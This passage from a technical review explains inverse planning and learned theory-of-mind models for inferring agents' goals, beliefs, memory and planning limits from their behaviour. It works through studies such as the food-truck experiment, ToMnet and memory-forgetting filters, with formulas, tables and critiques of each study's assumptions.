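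This kind of saving doesn't have to make behaviour noisy. Someone who leaves a distant wall off their map can still plan a precise route, and an observer can predict that removing the wall will not change that route. If the wall turns out to be in the way, the person will walk up to it and have to plan again. Two people who leave out different obstacles may consistently take different routes through the same maze. An observer who knows only how much detail they can handle could not predict which route each will take.

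## Inferring goals, beliefs and limits from observed actions

Someone who takes a roundabout route through a maze may have overlooked the short way or may prefer the long one. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the person's next trip, so an observer who sees only the route needs a way to weigh them. Inverse planning does this by inferring which goals, beliefs and limits would have produced the observed actions.

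### Two foods and a wall

The observer first lists the goals $g$ and limits $\ell$ that the agent might have, and gives each pair a prior probability based on what the observer knew beforehand. A forward model then gives the probability that an agent with each pair would take the observed action $a$. The observer multiplies this by the prior and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$P(g,\ell \mid a) = \frac{P(g,\ell)\,P(a \mid g,\ell)}{\sum_{g',\ell'} P(g',\ell')\,P(a \mid g',\ell')}$$

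To predict the next action $a'$, the observer averages over all the pairs, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

$$P(a' \mid a) = \sum_{g,\ell} P(g,\ell \mid a)\,P(a' \mid g,\ell)$$

Suppose an agent takes food A while food B is behind a wall. The observer starts with a 50 per cent probability that the agent prefers A and a 50 per cent probability that it can see over the wall. An agent that sees both foods takes its preferred food 90 per cent of the time. An agent that doesn't see B takes A 90 per cent of the time, whichever food it prefers.

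| Prefers | Sees B behind the wall | Prior | Chance of taking A | Probability after it takes A | Probability after it also takes B in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| A | No | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B | Yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| B | No | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

After the first action, the probability that the agent prefers A is 0.64. An observer who assumed the agent could see everything would put it at 0.90. The action is weaker evidence for a preference when the agent's failure to see B would explain it just as well.

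Now the agent comes across both foods in plain view and takes B. The probability that it prefers B rises to 0.83, and so does the probability that it can't see over the wall. The second choice is evidence about the agent's eyesight, even though nothing was hidden at the time, because it suggests that the agent prefers B, and an agent that prefers B would probably have taken B the first time if it had seen it.

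The observer who assumed full sight now has one choice in favour of each food and is back at 50 per cent. If B is behind the wall again, this observer gives A a probability of 50 per cent, while the observer who allowed for the limit gives it 83 per cent. If the agent does take A, their losses are 1 bit and 0.26 bits respectively. An observer who kept only the most probable pair would give A 90 per cent, which is too confident because the other three pairs together still have a quarter of the probability.

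More data of the same kind would not have settled the question. If the agent took A a hundred times with B behind the wall, the observer could rule out an agent that prefers B and sees it. The other three pairs predict this behaviour equally well, so the probability of a preference for A would never rise above two thirds. General proofs show that behaviour alone can't fully separate goals from limits, but in this case a single choice with both options in view helps a great deal.

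The observer also can't infer an explanation that isn't on the list. An agent that can see B but dislikes walking round walls would make the same two choices, and the observer would conclude that it has poor sight.

### How people read goals and false beliefs

Psychologists took up inverse planning as a theory of how people understand each other. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed participants a figure moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. They modeled the figure as planning efficient routes but sometimes straying from them, and calculated the probability of each goal from the path so far. They compared a version with one fixed goal to others in which the figure could change its goal or head for a subgoal on the way. A figure with one fixed goal is very unlikely to double back, and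 allowing the goal to change brought the model closer to participants' judgments.

The figures in those mazes knew where everything was. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this assumption in *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing*. Participants watched a student look for lunch on a campus with two parking spots shared by three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). In one scene, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

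Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene, and the procedure gives the same answer. There are six ways to rank three trucks. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. That leaves the two rankings with Mexican food first, and the return to the Korean truck rules out the one with Lebanese food second. The walk also shows that the student thought the Mexican truck might be on the other side of the building. A model that assumes the student always knows where each truck is parked can't explain the walk, because a student who knew would not have made it.

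In these studies, a good result means that the model's judgements match those of human observers. It doesn't show that the model or the observers are right about a real agent, because the student is a cartoon whose route the researchers drew.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added another limit, that people may not stick to their own plans. A common model divides the value of a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay until it arrives and $k$ sets how impatient the agent is. Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut is worth 5, and lunch at a vegetarian café three minutes beyond the doughnut shop is worth 8. Five minutes before the shop, the doughnut is worth $5/6 = 0.83$ and the lunch $8/9 = 0.89$, so the person heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 5 and the lunch only 2, so the person buys the doughnut instead.

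Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive agent, which doesn't foresee this reversal, from a sophisticated one, which does. In one of their examples, the doughnut shop has two branches, and a naive agent on its way to the café gives in at the farther one. Someone who had set out for doughnuts would normally have gone to the closer branch. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the shop. An observer who assumes that agents are consistent would have to attribute both routes to chance or an unusual preference.

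The person could also have taken the first route because they wanted doughnuts from the start but didn't know about the nearer branch. The observer could test this by telling them about that branch and seeing where they go next time.

### Agents with a mistaken model of the world

The student corrects the mistake about the Mexican truck as soon as the far spot comes into view. A mistake about how the world works, such as how quickly food grows back, can affect behaviour for much longer. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed a method for inferring such mistakes. They assume that the agent does what is best according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong, and they estimate that model together with the agent's rewards and penalties.

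In one example, a simulated animal moves between two feeding boxes where food appears and disappears at random. Each box shows one of five colours, and redder colours mean food is more likely but not certain. Food gives a reward of 1, pressing a button to open a box subtracts 0.3, and moving between boxes subtracts 0.4. The animal can also rest halfway for a small reward. It understands the structure of the task but assumes the wrong values for its parameters.

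| Chance per time step | True value | What the animal assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

A short calculation shows how these errors would affect behaviour. If food appears with probability $\gamma$ and disappears with probability $\epsilon$, the probability that a box contains food $n$ steps after the animal emptied it is

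$$p_n = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\epsilon}\left(1-(1-\gamma-\epsilon)^n\right)$$

For box 1, the true probability is 0.27 after two steps and 0.37 after three. The animal believes it is 0.34 after two. If it ignored the colours and considered only its next press, it would press once its estimate passed 0.3. It would press after two steps, one step earlier than an animal that knew the true probabilities.

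An animal with the correct probabilities and a slightly lower cost of pressing, say 0.25, would also press after two steps. The observer therefore can't tell from one early press whether the animal is too optimistic or just finds pressing easy. Longer waits can help, because the two explanations then imply different behaviour. The mistaken animal is too optimistic soon after emptying box 1 but too pessimistic much later, because it believes the box contains food 67 per cent of the time in the long run, when the true figure is 75 per cent. A lower cost, by contrast, makes pressing more attractive at any time.

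The observer sees the colours and the actions but not the animal's beliefs, so Wu and colleagues alternate between two steps. They first use provisional parameter values to estimate how probable each belief was at each moment. They then adjust those values to make the observed actions and the changes in belief more probable. Repeating these steps steadily improves the fit, although it can end at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They report that the method recovered the simulated animal's model and rewards.

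This version assumes that the observer sees exactly what the agent sees. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In the paper, a simulated agent steers towards a target, called a firefly, in a task that neuroscientists use with animals. Noise in the agent's nervous system distorts what it perceives, and the observer knows only the true state of the world and the agent's movements.

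The observer must consider many possible sequences of perceptions, each leading to different beliefs. It must also know what a rational agent would do under any combination of mistaken assumptions and rewards, and computing this separately for each combination would be very slow. Kwon and colleagues instead trained one pair of neural networks on the whole family of tasks, with the assumptions and rewards as an extra input. This let them search for the combination that best explained an agent's movements, averaging over samples of what the agent might have perceived.

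They too report recovering the true model. They tested simulated agents first because a real animal's assumptions are unknown, so there would be nothing to check the answer against. Success on simulated agents doesn't show that real animals are rational in the sense the method needs. If an animal acts partly out of habit, the method will still find the mistaken beliefs that make its behaviour look most rational.

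### Agents that don't plan far enough ahead

An agent can know exactly how its world works and still not think far enough ahead. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star is just as short but takes more searching to find, and the agent chooses the blue star. Softmax choice can't explain the difference, because it depends only on the true value of each option, which is the same in both mazes.

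Their model gives the agent a planning budget $\beta$, such as the number of steps it looks ahead. (This is a different quantity from the $\beta$ in softmax choice.) The observer infers how probable each budget is and averages over them:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_\beta P(\beta)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$$

Jacob and colleagues use planning methods that improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point, because running a separate plan for every budget would take a long time. A search that looks 20 steps ahead has to look one step ahead first, then two, and so on. One long search therefore also provides the answers for all the shorter budgets.

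They tested the idea on simulated agents in mazes and on two sets of human data. In the first, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about how the listener will interpret the description. The second is a set of online chess games, where the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The table shows how often each model predicted the next step in the maze, the colour the speaker meant, or the next chess move.

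| Task | Same budget for everyone | Best rival with an inferred parameter | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | 5–16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 83.0–83.3% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.0–83.3% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The improvement was large only in the mazes, where the simulated agents planned exactly as the model assumes. With people, the gain was about half a percentage point or less in chess, and there was no consistent gain in the colour game. An observer who only wants to predict these people's next move would have little reason to infer their budgets.

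The budgets may still be informative in themselves. In chess, the inferred budget was larger for stronger players, for players with stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed not to consider the listener's point of view at all. However, the larger budgets of stronger chess players may reflect better intuition as well as deeper search. The model uses the same neural network to judge positions at a glance for every player, so it can only represent better intuition as a bigger budget.

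### Slips, short plans and misremembered goals

A limited planning budget can't explain why someone drops a block by accident. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) includes three sources of mistakes. The agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. It may plan only a few steps ahead, act on that partial plan and then plan again. It may also carry out an action it didn't intend.

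In one experiment, an agent in a maze tries to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, using keys that each work once. In one film, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, when it should have collected two more keys first, and gets stuck. Participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. A softmax agent that plans perfectly would not waste a key like this. A model that assumed such an agent therefore assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, which the agent could reach without keys.

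In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. In one film, it spelled "paer" before correcting itself. People immediately inferred "pear", and so did the model that allows for confused goals. The softmax model favored "reap", because getting from "paer" to "reap" takes fewer moves.

Each experiment used 16 films. The correlation between the full model and people's average judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks. After exclusions, the averages came from 18 people for the gems and 27 for the blocks. Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to fit these same judgements, although they also checked that the full model did well across most settings. As with the food trucks, the researchers designed the agents' paths themselves.

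A model with simple choice noise was sometimes enough. It did slightly better than the full model on films that contained only slips. It also did well on the block films with short-sighted plans, probably because the agent could undo these mistakes in one or two moves. An observer gains most from modelling the planning process when a mistake has lasting consequences, as with the wasted key.

People could allow for a mistake without being able to identify it. Just after watching a film that contained a mistake, 81 per cent of participants in the gem experiment and 70 per cent in the block experiment said there had been one, but participants correctly identified accidental actions only 20 per cent of the time.

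### Drivers who overlook things

A person may also plan carefully with part of the scene missing, like the participants in the maze study by Ho, Abel and colleagues who left some obstacles off their mental map. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Cognitive Biases with Attention-Aware Inverse Planning*, turn that theory round to infer what a driver tends to overlook. The modelled driver picks a set of objects $C$ to pay attention to and plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of picking a set is

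$$P(C) \propto \exp\big(V(C) - |C| + H_\lambda(C)\big)$$

$V(C)$ is the reward that the resulting plan would actually earn, $|C|$ is the number of objects in the set, and $H_\lambda(C)$ is the driver's bias. For instance, a bias of −10 towards ice subtracts 10 for each ice patch in the set. The observer looks for the biases that make the driver's routes most probable, summing over all the sets the driver might have attended to.

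In a small gridworld, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice itself has no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it 40 per cent of the time. In one scene, a driver with no bias avoids both ice patches. A driver with a bias of −10 drives over the first patch but avoids the second, where a slip could cause a crash into parked cars. A driver with a bias of −100 drives over both.

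Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 and tried to recover the biases from 125 trips per driver. They succeeded fairly well for ice and cones but had much more trouble with parked cars. The formula suggests that this is because the bias for parked cars hardly ever affects what the driver does, so an observer can learn little about it from the driver's trips. If a parked car is in the way, overlooking it turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, so even a bias of −50 is not enough to make the driver ignore it. If the car is out of the way, the driver takes the same route whether or not it notices the car. For the same reason, an observer who misjudges the bias will seldom make a bad prediction, at least until the driver meets a situation where overlooking a parked car is less clearly harmful.

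Most work on learning from behaviour uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent finds rewarding and assumes that the agent sees everything. It would therefore infer that a driver who overlooks ice likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tried the method on 100 trips by a simulated driver who crossed two ice patches about equally often. They let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and patience. The resulting model mostly crossed only the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers chose this scene to show that the method can fail, so the result isn't evidence of how often it fails.

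They then used ten real traffic scenes from a public dataset by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a neural network drove one car and could see just one other vehicle at a time. Three biases affected which vehicle the network noticed, based on each vehicle's position relative to the car's heading, its direction of travel and whether it was getting closer. For each of 215 sets of biases, the researchers generated 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes of driving, and reliably recovered the biases from them. The estimates were worse with less driving.

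The drivers in these tests were all simulated using the model's own rules. Each chose what to notice at the start of a trip and kept to that choice throughout. The researchers also knew the rewards. A real driver may notice a car halfway through a manoeuvre, and 12 minutes might not be enough to estimate that driver's biases.

A mistake on the road could fit several of these models. Someone who slides on ice may not have looked far enough ahead, may tend to overlook ice, or may think that ice is less slippery than it is. An observer can tell the first two apart when the ice is right in front of the car, because a driver who plans only a few steps ahead will avoid it, while one who overlooks ice will not. A driver who underestimates how slippery ice is would also cross it but, unlike one who overlooks it, might steer around it when the detour is short.

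### Inferring how fast an agent forgets

The methods described so far assume that the agent perfectly remembers everything it noticed. Zhu and colleagues, whose maze with a side room appeared earlier, jointly infer how fast an agent forgets and what it remembers at each moment.

Their agent stores every observation and action, but its copies can change. At each step, each stored sighting of the object in the side room has a probability $\theta$ of turning into a default value. Writing $\tilde h_t$ for the agent's possibly corrupted memory at time $t$, the model is

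$$\tilde h_t \sim f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde b_t(s) = P(s \mid \tilde h_t), \qquad P(a_t) \propto \exp\big(\tau\,Q(\tilde b_t, a_t)\big)$$

The first part adds the latest observation and action to memory, then corrupts the memory at random. The second works out the belief that follows from what is left, and the third uses softmax to choose an action based on that belief. A perfect reasoner can update its old belief with each new observation and forget the details. Because this agent can lose observations that its earlier conclusions relied on, it has to work out its belief again from its whole remembered history, and the belief can change even when the agent has seen nothing new.

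Each agent learns the best policy for its own forgetting rate. The earlier agent with perfect memory has a rate of 0, and the earlier one that skips the room has a rate of 1. An agent with a rate of 0.4 stays for several sightings before it leaves, and one with a rate of 0.7 leaves, forgets and goes back to check.

A single sighting survives $n$ steps with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. When $\theta$ is 0.4, the chance that it survives two steps is 36 per cent. If the agent looks three times in a row, the chance that at least one sighting is left two steps after the last look is 56 per cent. When $\theta$ is 0.7, the two extra looks raise the chance only from 9 to 12 per cent, which may be why the agent with that rate doesn't rely on them.

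To infer the rate, the observer has to consider every way in which the agent's memory might have decayed, and the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. Zhu and colleagues use an approximation called a nested particle filter. It keeps a set of candidate forgetting rates and, for each one, a collection of guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After each action, the filter

1. lets each guessed memory decay at its candidate rate;
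2. works out what an agent with that memory would believe, and how likely it would be to take the action that the observer saw;
3. gives more weight to the guesses that made the action likely;
4. gives more weight to the candidate rates whose guesses did well overall.

Suppose there are two candidate forgetting rates, 0.1 and 0.7 per step, and the agent has seen the object once. One step later, it turns back towards the room. An agent that still remembers the object turns back 2 per cent of the time, and one that has forgotten it does so 80 per cent of the time. The probability of turning back is then $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.8$, or about 10 per cent, at the lower rate and 57 per cent at the higher one. If the two rates were equally probable before, the higher one now has a probability of 85 per cent. The observer also learns that the agent has almost certainly forgotten the object,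 since even at the lower rate the probability that it has is 82 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on agents with eleven forgetting rates, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, and ran each test with five random seeds. The observer began with equal probabilities for all eleven rates and watched for 100 steps. Most of the improvement in its estimate came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. By step 45, the average error in the estimated rate was 90 per cent lower than after the first step, and by step 78 it was 95 per cent lower. The final error was 0.0087.

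The observer can often infer a lot from the first action alone, presumably because an agent that goes straight past the room probably can't remember anything. Intermediate forgetting rates are harder to tell apart. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the observer found 0.4 and 0.6 about equally plausible for a while before settling on 0.4. Agents with these two rates often act alike in this maze, so confusing them may do little harm to predictions there. It could matter more elsewhere, because an agent still remembers a single sighting after two steps 36 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.4, but only 16 per cent of the time at 0.6.

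The observer in these tests had a lot of help. The agents were simulated, and the observer knew the maze, saw what the agents saw and had their policies for every possible forgetting rate. Above all, Zhu and colleagues gave it the correct memory model, so it only had to choose the rate from a list that always included the right one. As they acknowledge, their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. A person might repeat "ball, ball, ball" all the way to the junction, or forget only when distracted. The filter would still settle on some forgetting rate for that person, and its answer would not show that a rate was the wrong way to describe them.

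It is also unclear how much randomness in the agent's choices the method can tolerate. The main text of the paper calls $\tau$ an inverse temperature, so higher values make choices more consistent, as in the formula above, but the appendix describes higher values as more random. The main results use $\tau = 3$, and the method was slower and less accurate at $\tau = 10$. The appendix attributes this to random actions carrying less information. But if the researchers used the formula in the main text, the agents at $\tau = 10$ were the most consistent, and the explanation must be different.

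As a demonstration, Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that uses these estimates to decide when to help. It can remind the agent of what it saw or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant learned to leave agents alone if their forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower, and to give both reminders and directions to those in the middle of the range. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on directions because these agents would forget a reminder almost immediately. The simulated agents always believed reminders and followed directions whenever they were unsure enough. To help people who might ignore it, the assistant would need to model their trust as well as their memory.

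## Training a model to predict unfamiliar agents

The observers in the last section all started with a description of how the agent works. Zhu and colleagues' filter, for instance, started with the right model of forgetting and only estimated the rate. When nobody can write such a description, an observer can record many agents and train a neural network to predict what they do. The network can also predict new agents, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on.

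A specified planner can predict a new agent after observing little of its behaviour. But someone has to supply the rules, and comparing many combinations of goals, beliefs and limits can take a lot of computing for each agent. A trained network does most of its computing during training and then predicts quickly, but it needs many agents to learn from, and it is hard to see what it has learned. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that an ordinary trained network also lacks the separate quantities for beliefs and desires that a specified planner has. An observer can change one of those quantities in the planner and work out what the agent would do instead.

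Specifying a planner makes most sense when the observer knows the agent's limits or has little data. Learning a model makes more sense when there are many recordings and no good theory of the agents that produced them.

### The theory-of-mind network

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced the learned approach with a network called ToMnet. It has three modules:

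- The character net reads recordings of the agent's past episodes. It turns each one into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The result describes what stays the same about the agent, such as which object it prefers.
- The mental-state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode. Its output describes what may have changed, such as what the agent has seen.
- The prediction net combines both descriptions with the current state of the world. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action, for the objects it will pick up and for the squares it will visit.

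With $\tau_j$ for a past episode, $\tau_{\text{now}}$ for the current one and $s$ for the state of the world, the prediction for action $a$ is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}}), \qquad e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}}, e_{\text{char}})$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the first two modules and $\hat\pi$ is the third.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three together to reduce log loss. In each training example, the network received a few past episodes of one unnamed agent and predicted what that agent would do in a new one. Over many examples, the network's weights came to encode what the agents had in common, while the two descriptions encoded what was particular to each agent. The weights thus act as a prior, which the descriptions update.

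The agents were in gridworlds of 11 by 11 squares with walls and four objects, and could move in four directions or stay in place. ToMnet received the whole grid and every action as input, but not the agent's rewards, policy or field of view.

### What a single action reveals

The first agents ignored their surroundings. Each had a fixed probability for each of the five actions, which the researchers drew at random from a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution has a parameter, $\alpha$, that sets how varied an agent's behaviour is. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an agent nearly always repeats one action, and at $\alpha = 3$ it mixes all five. If the observer has seen $n$ actions and $k$ of them were the action in question, the ideal prediction for that action is

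$$\frac{k + \alpha}{n + 5\alpha}$$

| Agents | Nothing seen | One action seen, chance of a repeat | Same action seen five times, chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-deterministic ($\alpha = 0.01$) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Variable ($\alpha = 3$) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents of each kind, and the predictions closely followed the formula. Before the first action, an observer cannot predict what either kind of agent will do. Seeing one action makes the near-deterministic agent highly predictable but barely helps with the variable one.

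The network learns expectations that are specific to the agents it trained on. Suppose an observer that expects near-deterministic agents meets a variable one. After seeing one action, the observer gives each of the other four a probability of about 0.01, but the agent's next action is one of those four 75% of the time, so the average log loss is about 5 bits. The loss would be 2.31 bits for an observer with the right expectations and 2.32 for one that always gave the five actions equal probabilities. Training on the wrong agents can therefore be much worse than no training. ToMnet also predicted less well when the researchers tested it on a different population.

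Another ToMnet was trained on a mixture of both kinds of agent, so it also had to infer which kind it was observing. The first action doesn't distinguish them, because all five actions are equally likely in both populations. An ideal observer who starts at 50 per cent should raise the probability that the agent is near-deterministic to 79 per cent if the second action repeats the first, and lower it to 5 per cent otherwise. ToMnet learned to approximate this inference.

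In these experiments, the network trained on 640,000 examples to approximate a one-line formula. Anyone who knew how the researchers had generated the agents could have used the formula without training a network.

The advantage of learning is that the same design works when the formula is harder to write. Rabinowitz and colleagues next used agents that saw the whole grid and planned the best route to an object they liked. A fifth of these agents received a penalty of 0.5 for every move, compared with 0.01 for the rest, so they usually went to the nearest object. After seeing one agent go out of its way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange again from anywhere in a new grid. After seeing another take the nearest object, which was green, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would go to a nearby object. Inverse planning draws similar conclusions from explicit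 assumptions about rewards and effort, which ToMnet was not given.

### Blind agents and agents without memory

The next agents were themselves neural networks trained by trial and error. To earn the full reward, an agent had to step on a subgoal and then pick up its preferred object. Picking up any other object ended the episode.

| Agent | What it perceives | Memory within an episode | What ToMnet predicted |
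|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Its last action and reward | Yes | Keeps going until it hits a wall, then turns |
| Sighted, memoryless | The 5 by 5 squares around it | No | Takes objects as it comes across them |
| Sighted, remembering | The 5 by 5 squares around it | Yes | Explores the interior and looks for the subgoal |

The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. They made four versions of each trained agent by relabelling the objects it saw, so each set of 120 came from only 30 separately trained networks.

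Nobody told ToMnet which type of agent it was watching. The table gives its losses on the test agents with different modules in place.

| Modules | Next action | Objects picked up | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither description of the agent | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual for neural networks, the fall from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the probability ToMnet typically gave the agent's actual action rose from 33 to 48 per cent. The character net accounts for most of the improvement in predicting objects, as expected if an agent's preference never changes. The current episode also helps to predict the next action.

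Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the full ToMnet with descriptions taken from other agents. Its loss on the next action rose to 1.69 with the wrong character description, 1.20 with the wrong mental-state description and 2.02 with both wrong. Assigning equal probabilities to all five actions would give a loss of 1.61, so ToMnet relied on the character description enough that a wrong one made its predictions worse than chance.

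The paper reports these losses only as averages over the three types of agent, so they don't show whether blindness or lack of memory made an agent easier to predict.

At first, the researchers could make little sense of the numbers in the character description. They then added a penalty for each bit of information in the description, much like the one used in policy compression. This pushed the network to keep only information that improved its predictions. Two of the eight numbers now distinguished the three types of agent, two more identified the agent's preferred object, and the other four carried no information.

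Rabinowitz and colleagues also discovered from the simplified description that the sighted, memoryless agents fell into two groups. One group explored by following walls on the left and the other by following walls on the right, both standard ways to get around a maze without memory. An observer who knew only what these agents could see and remember would have had to guess which side each agent followed, but could have learned it by watching.

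The description contained no information about the preferences of blind agents. These agents could not see the objects, so their preferences did not affect where they went. An observer therefore can't infer these preferences from behaviour, but doesn't need them to predict the agents as long as they stay blind.

### Objects that move out of sight

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes made the four objects swap places at the moment an agent stepped on the subgoal. An agent with a view of 5 by 5 squares could see what happened up to two squares away. If its preferred object moved within that range, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. If the object moved where the agent couldn't see it, the agent's next action didn't change.

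ToMnet's input included every swap, just as the children knew where Maxi's chocolate was, but it still predicted that agents who had not seen the object move would head for its old location. It did so even when no swaps occurred during training. Episodes without swaps evidently show enough about what agents respond to, since an agent walks past an object just out of view as if it weren't there.

ToMnet learned only approximately where the agent's view ends. It predicted that changes far from the agent would slightly affect its next action, when they had no effect. A planner with the correct observation function would predict no effect without any training, whereas a network has to learn from examples that distant squares don't matter.

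Agents with narrower views sometimes reacted faster. Those that saw only a 3-by-3 block of squares changed their next action more in response to an adjacent swap than those that saw a 9-by-9 block. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that an agent with a wide view can wait a step before reacting, while one with a narrow view may lose sight of the object if it takes another step first.

In a final experiment, the agents also reported where they believed each object was, and ToMnet was trained to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with narrower views would report more false beliefs. Its character description clearly separated blind agents and those with 3 by 3 views from the rest, but hardly distinguished agents with 7 by 7 views from those with 9 by 9 views. Either these last two kinds of agent behave too similarly to tell apart, or telling them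 apart improves prediction too little to justify the extra information.

This experiment required access to the agents' beliefs during training, and Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to the real world, where such access is rare. ToMnet also always had a complete view of the grid, whereas human observers, like the agents they predict, usually see only part of the scene.

### Adding a better memory and readable beliefs

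ToMnet compresses each agent's past into one short description, so it can lose details from long ago that it needs for its predictions. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor, ToMMY, that stores individual moments from past episodes and looks up the ones that resemble the present.

The test environment was a row of rooms where the light was on only in the room the agent occupied, so the observer could see nothing elsewhere. In the hardest test, the agent started in a room with several keys, walked through a second room and found a box in a third. The box's colour showed which key the agent needed. As the agent walked back, the keys might swap places without its knowledge. To predict where the agent would go, the observer had to recall both the box's colour and the keys' original positions. ToMMY predicted the agent's path more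 accurately than ToMnet.

Memory didn't help with every rare event. Agents picked up objects so rarely that the models learned to predict pickups only when Nguyen and colleagues showed them more examples during training. Cuzzolin hopes that a theory of mind can help with rare situations, but doesn't explain how a model that learns from observation could do this with so few examples.

Doering and colleagues tried to make a learned predictor easier to inspect. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food or classes. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. The network estimates the preferences from ten past trips. It estimates the beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, since a person who suddenly stops visiting a favourite café may think it has shut. Another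 part of the network predicts the destination using only these two estimates and a summary of the current route. An observer can therefore edit an estimated belief or preference and see how the prediction changes.

The researchers compared this network with Bayesian inverse planning. Their baseline used how often the pedestrian had gone to each destination and the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct destination first when the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training.

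| Share of the route seen | Familiar pedestrians: network | Familiar pedestrians: Bayesian | New pedestrians: network | New pedestrians: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.4% | 24.8% | 17.3% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 34.4% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| 75% | 47.9% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 51.9% | 94.4% | 55.9% | 94.2% |

A random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time, so the network had learned a good deal from 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians. Its main advantage over the Bayesian model was that it needed no built-in description of how pedestrians move. But it never clearly beat the Bayesian model here, and it did worse on new pedestrians at every stage of the route. When the pedestrians had familiar combinations of beliefs, the network was slightly ahead between 40 and 60 per cent of the way along, but only for pedestrians it had been trained on. For new pedestrians, it was right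 36.1 per cent of the time at the halfway point, compared with 40.4 per cent for the Bayesian model.

The Bayesian model's advantage over the network is largest at the end of the route, where the destination is visible. The network averages over every point on the route and has no signal that the trip is over, so it gives the last point little weight. The Bayesian model assumes that the whole route is a short way to some destination. It had the advantage because this assumption matched the simulator, and it might lose that advantage with real pedestrians who wander.

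The network's belief estimates were weak. It correctly judged whether a pedestrian thought a destination was open in 76.1 per cent of cases, but pedestrians believed at most five of the 24 destinations were closed, so always answering "open" would have been right at least 79 per cent of the time. The network did find some false beliefs, which always answering "open" would never do. Its F1 score for destinations believed closed, which combines the share of them it found with the share of its "closed" answers that were right, was 33 per cent. Removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

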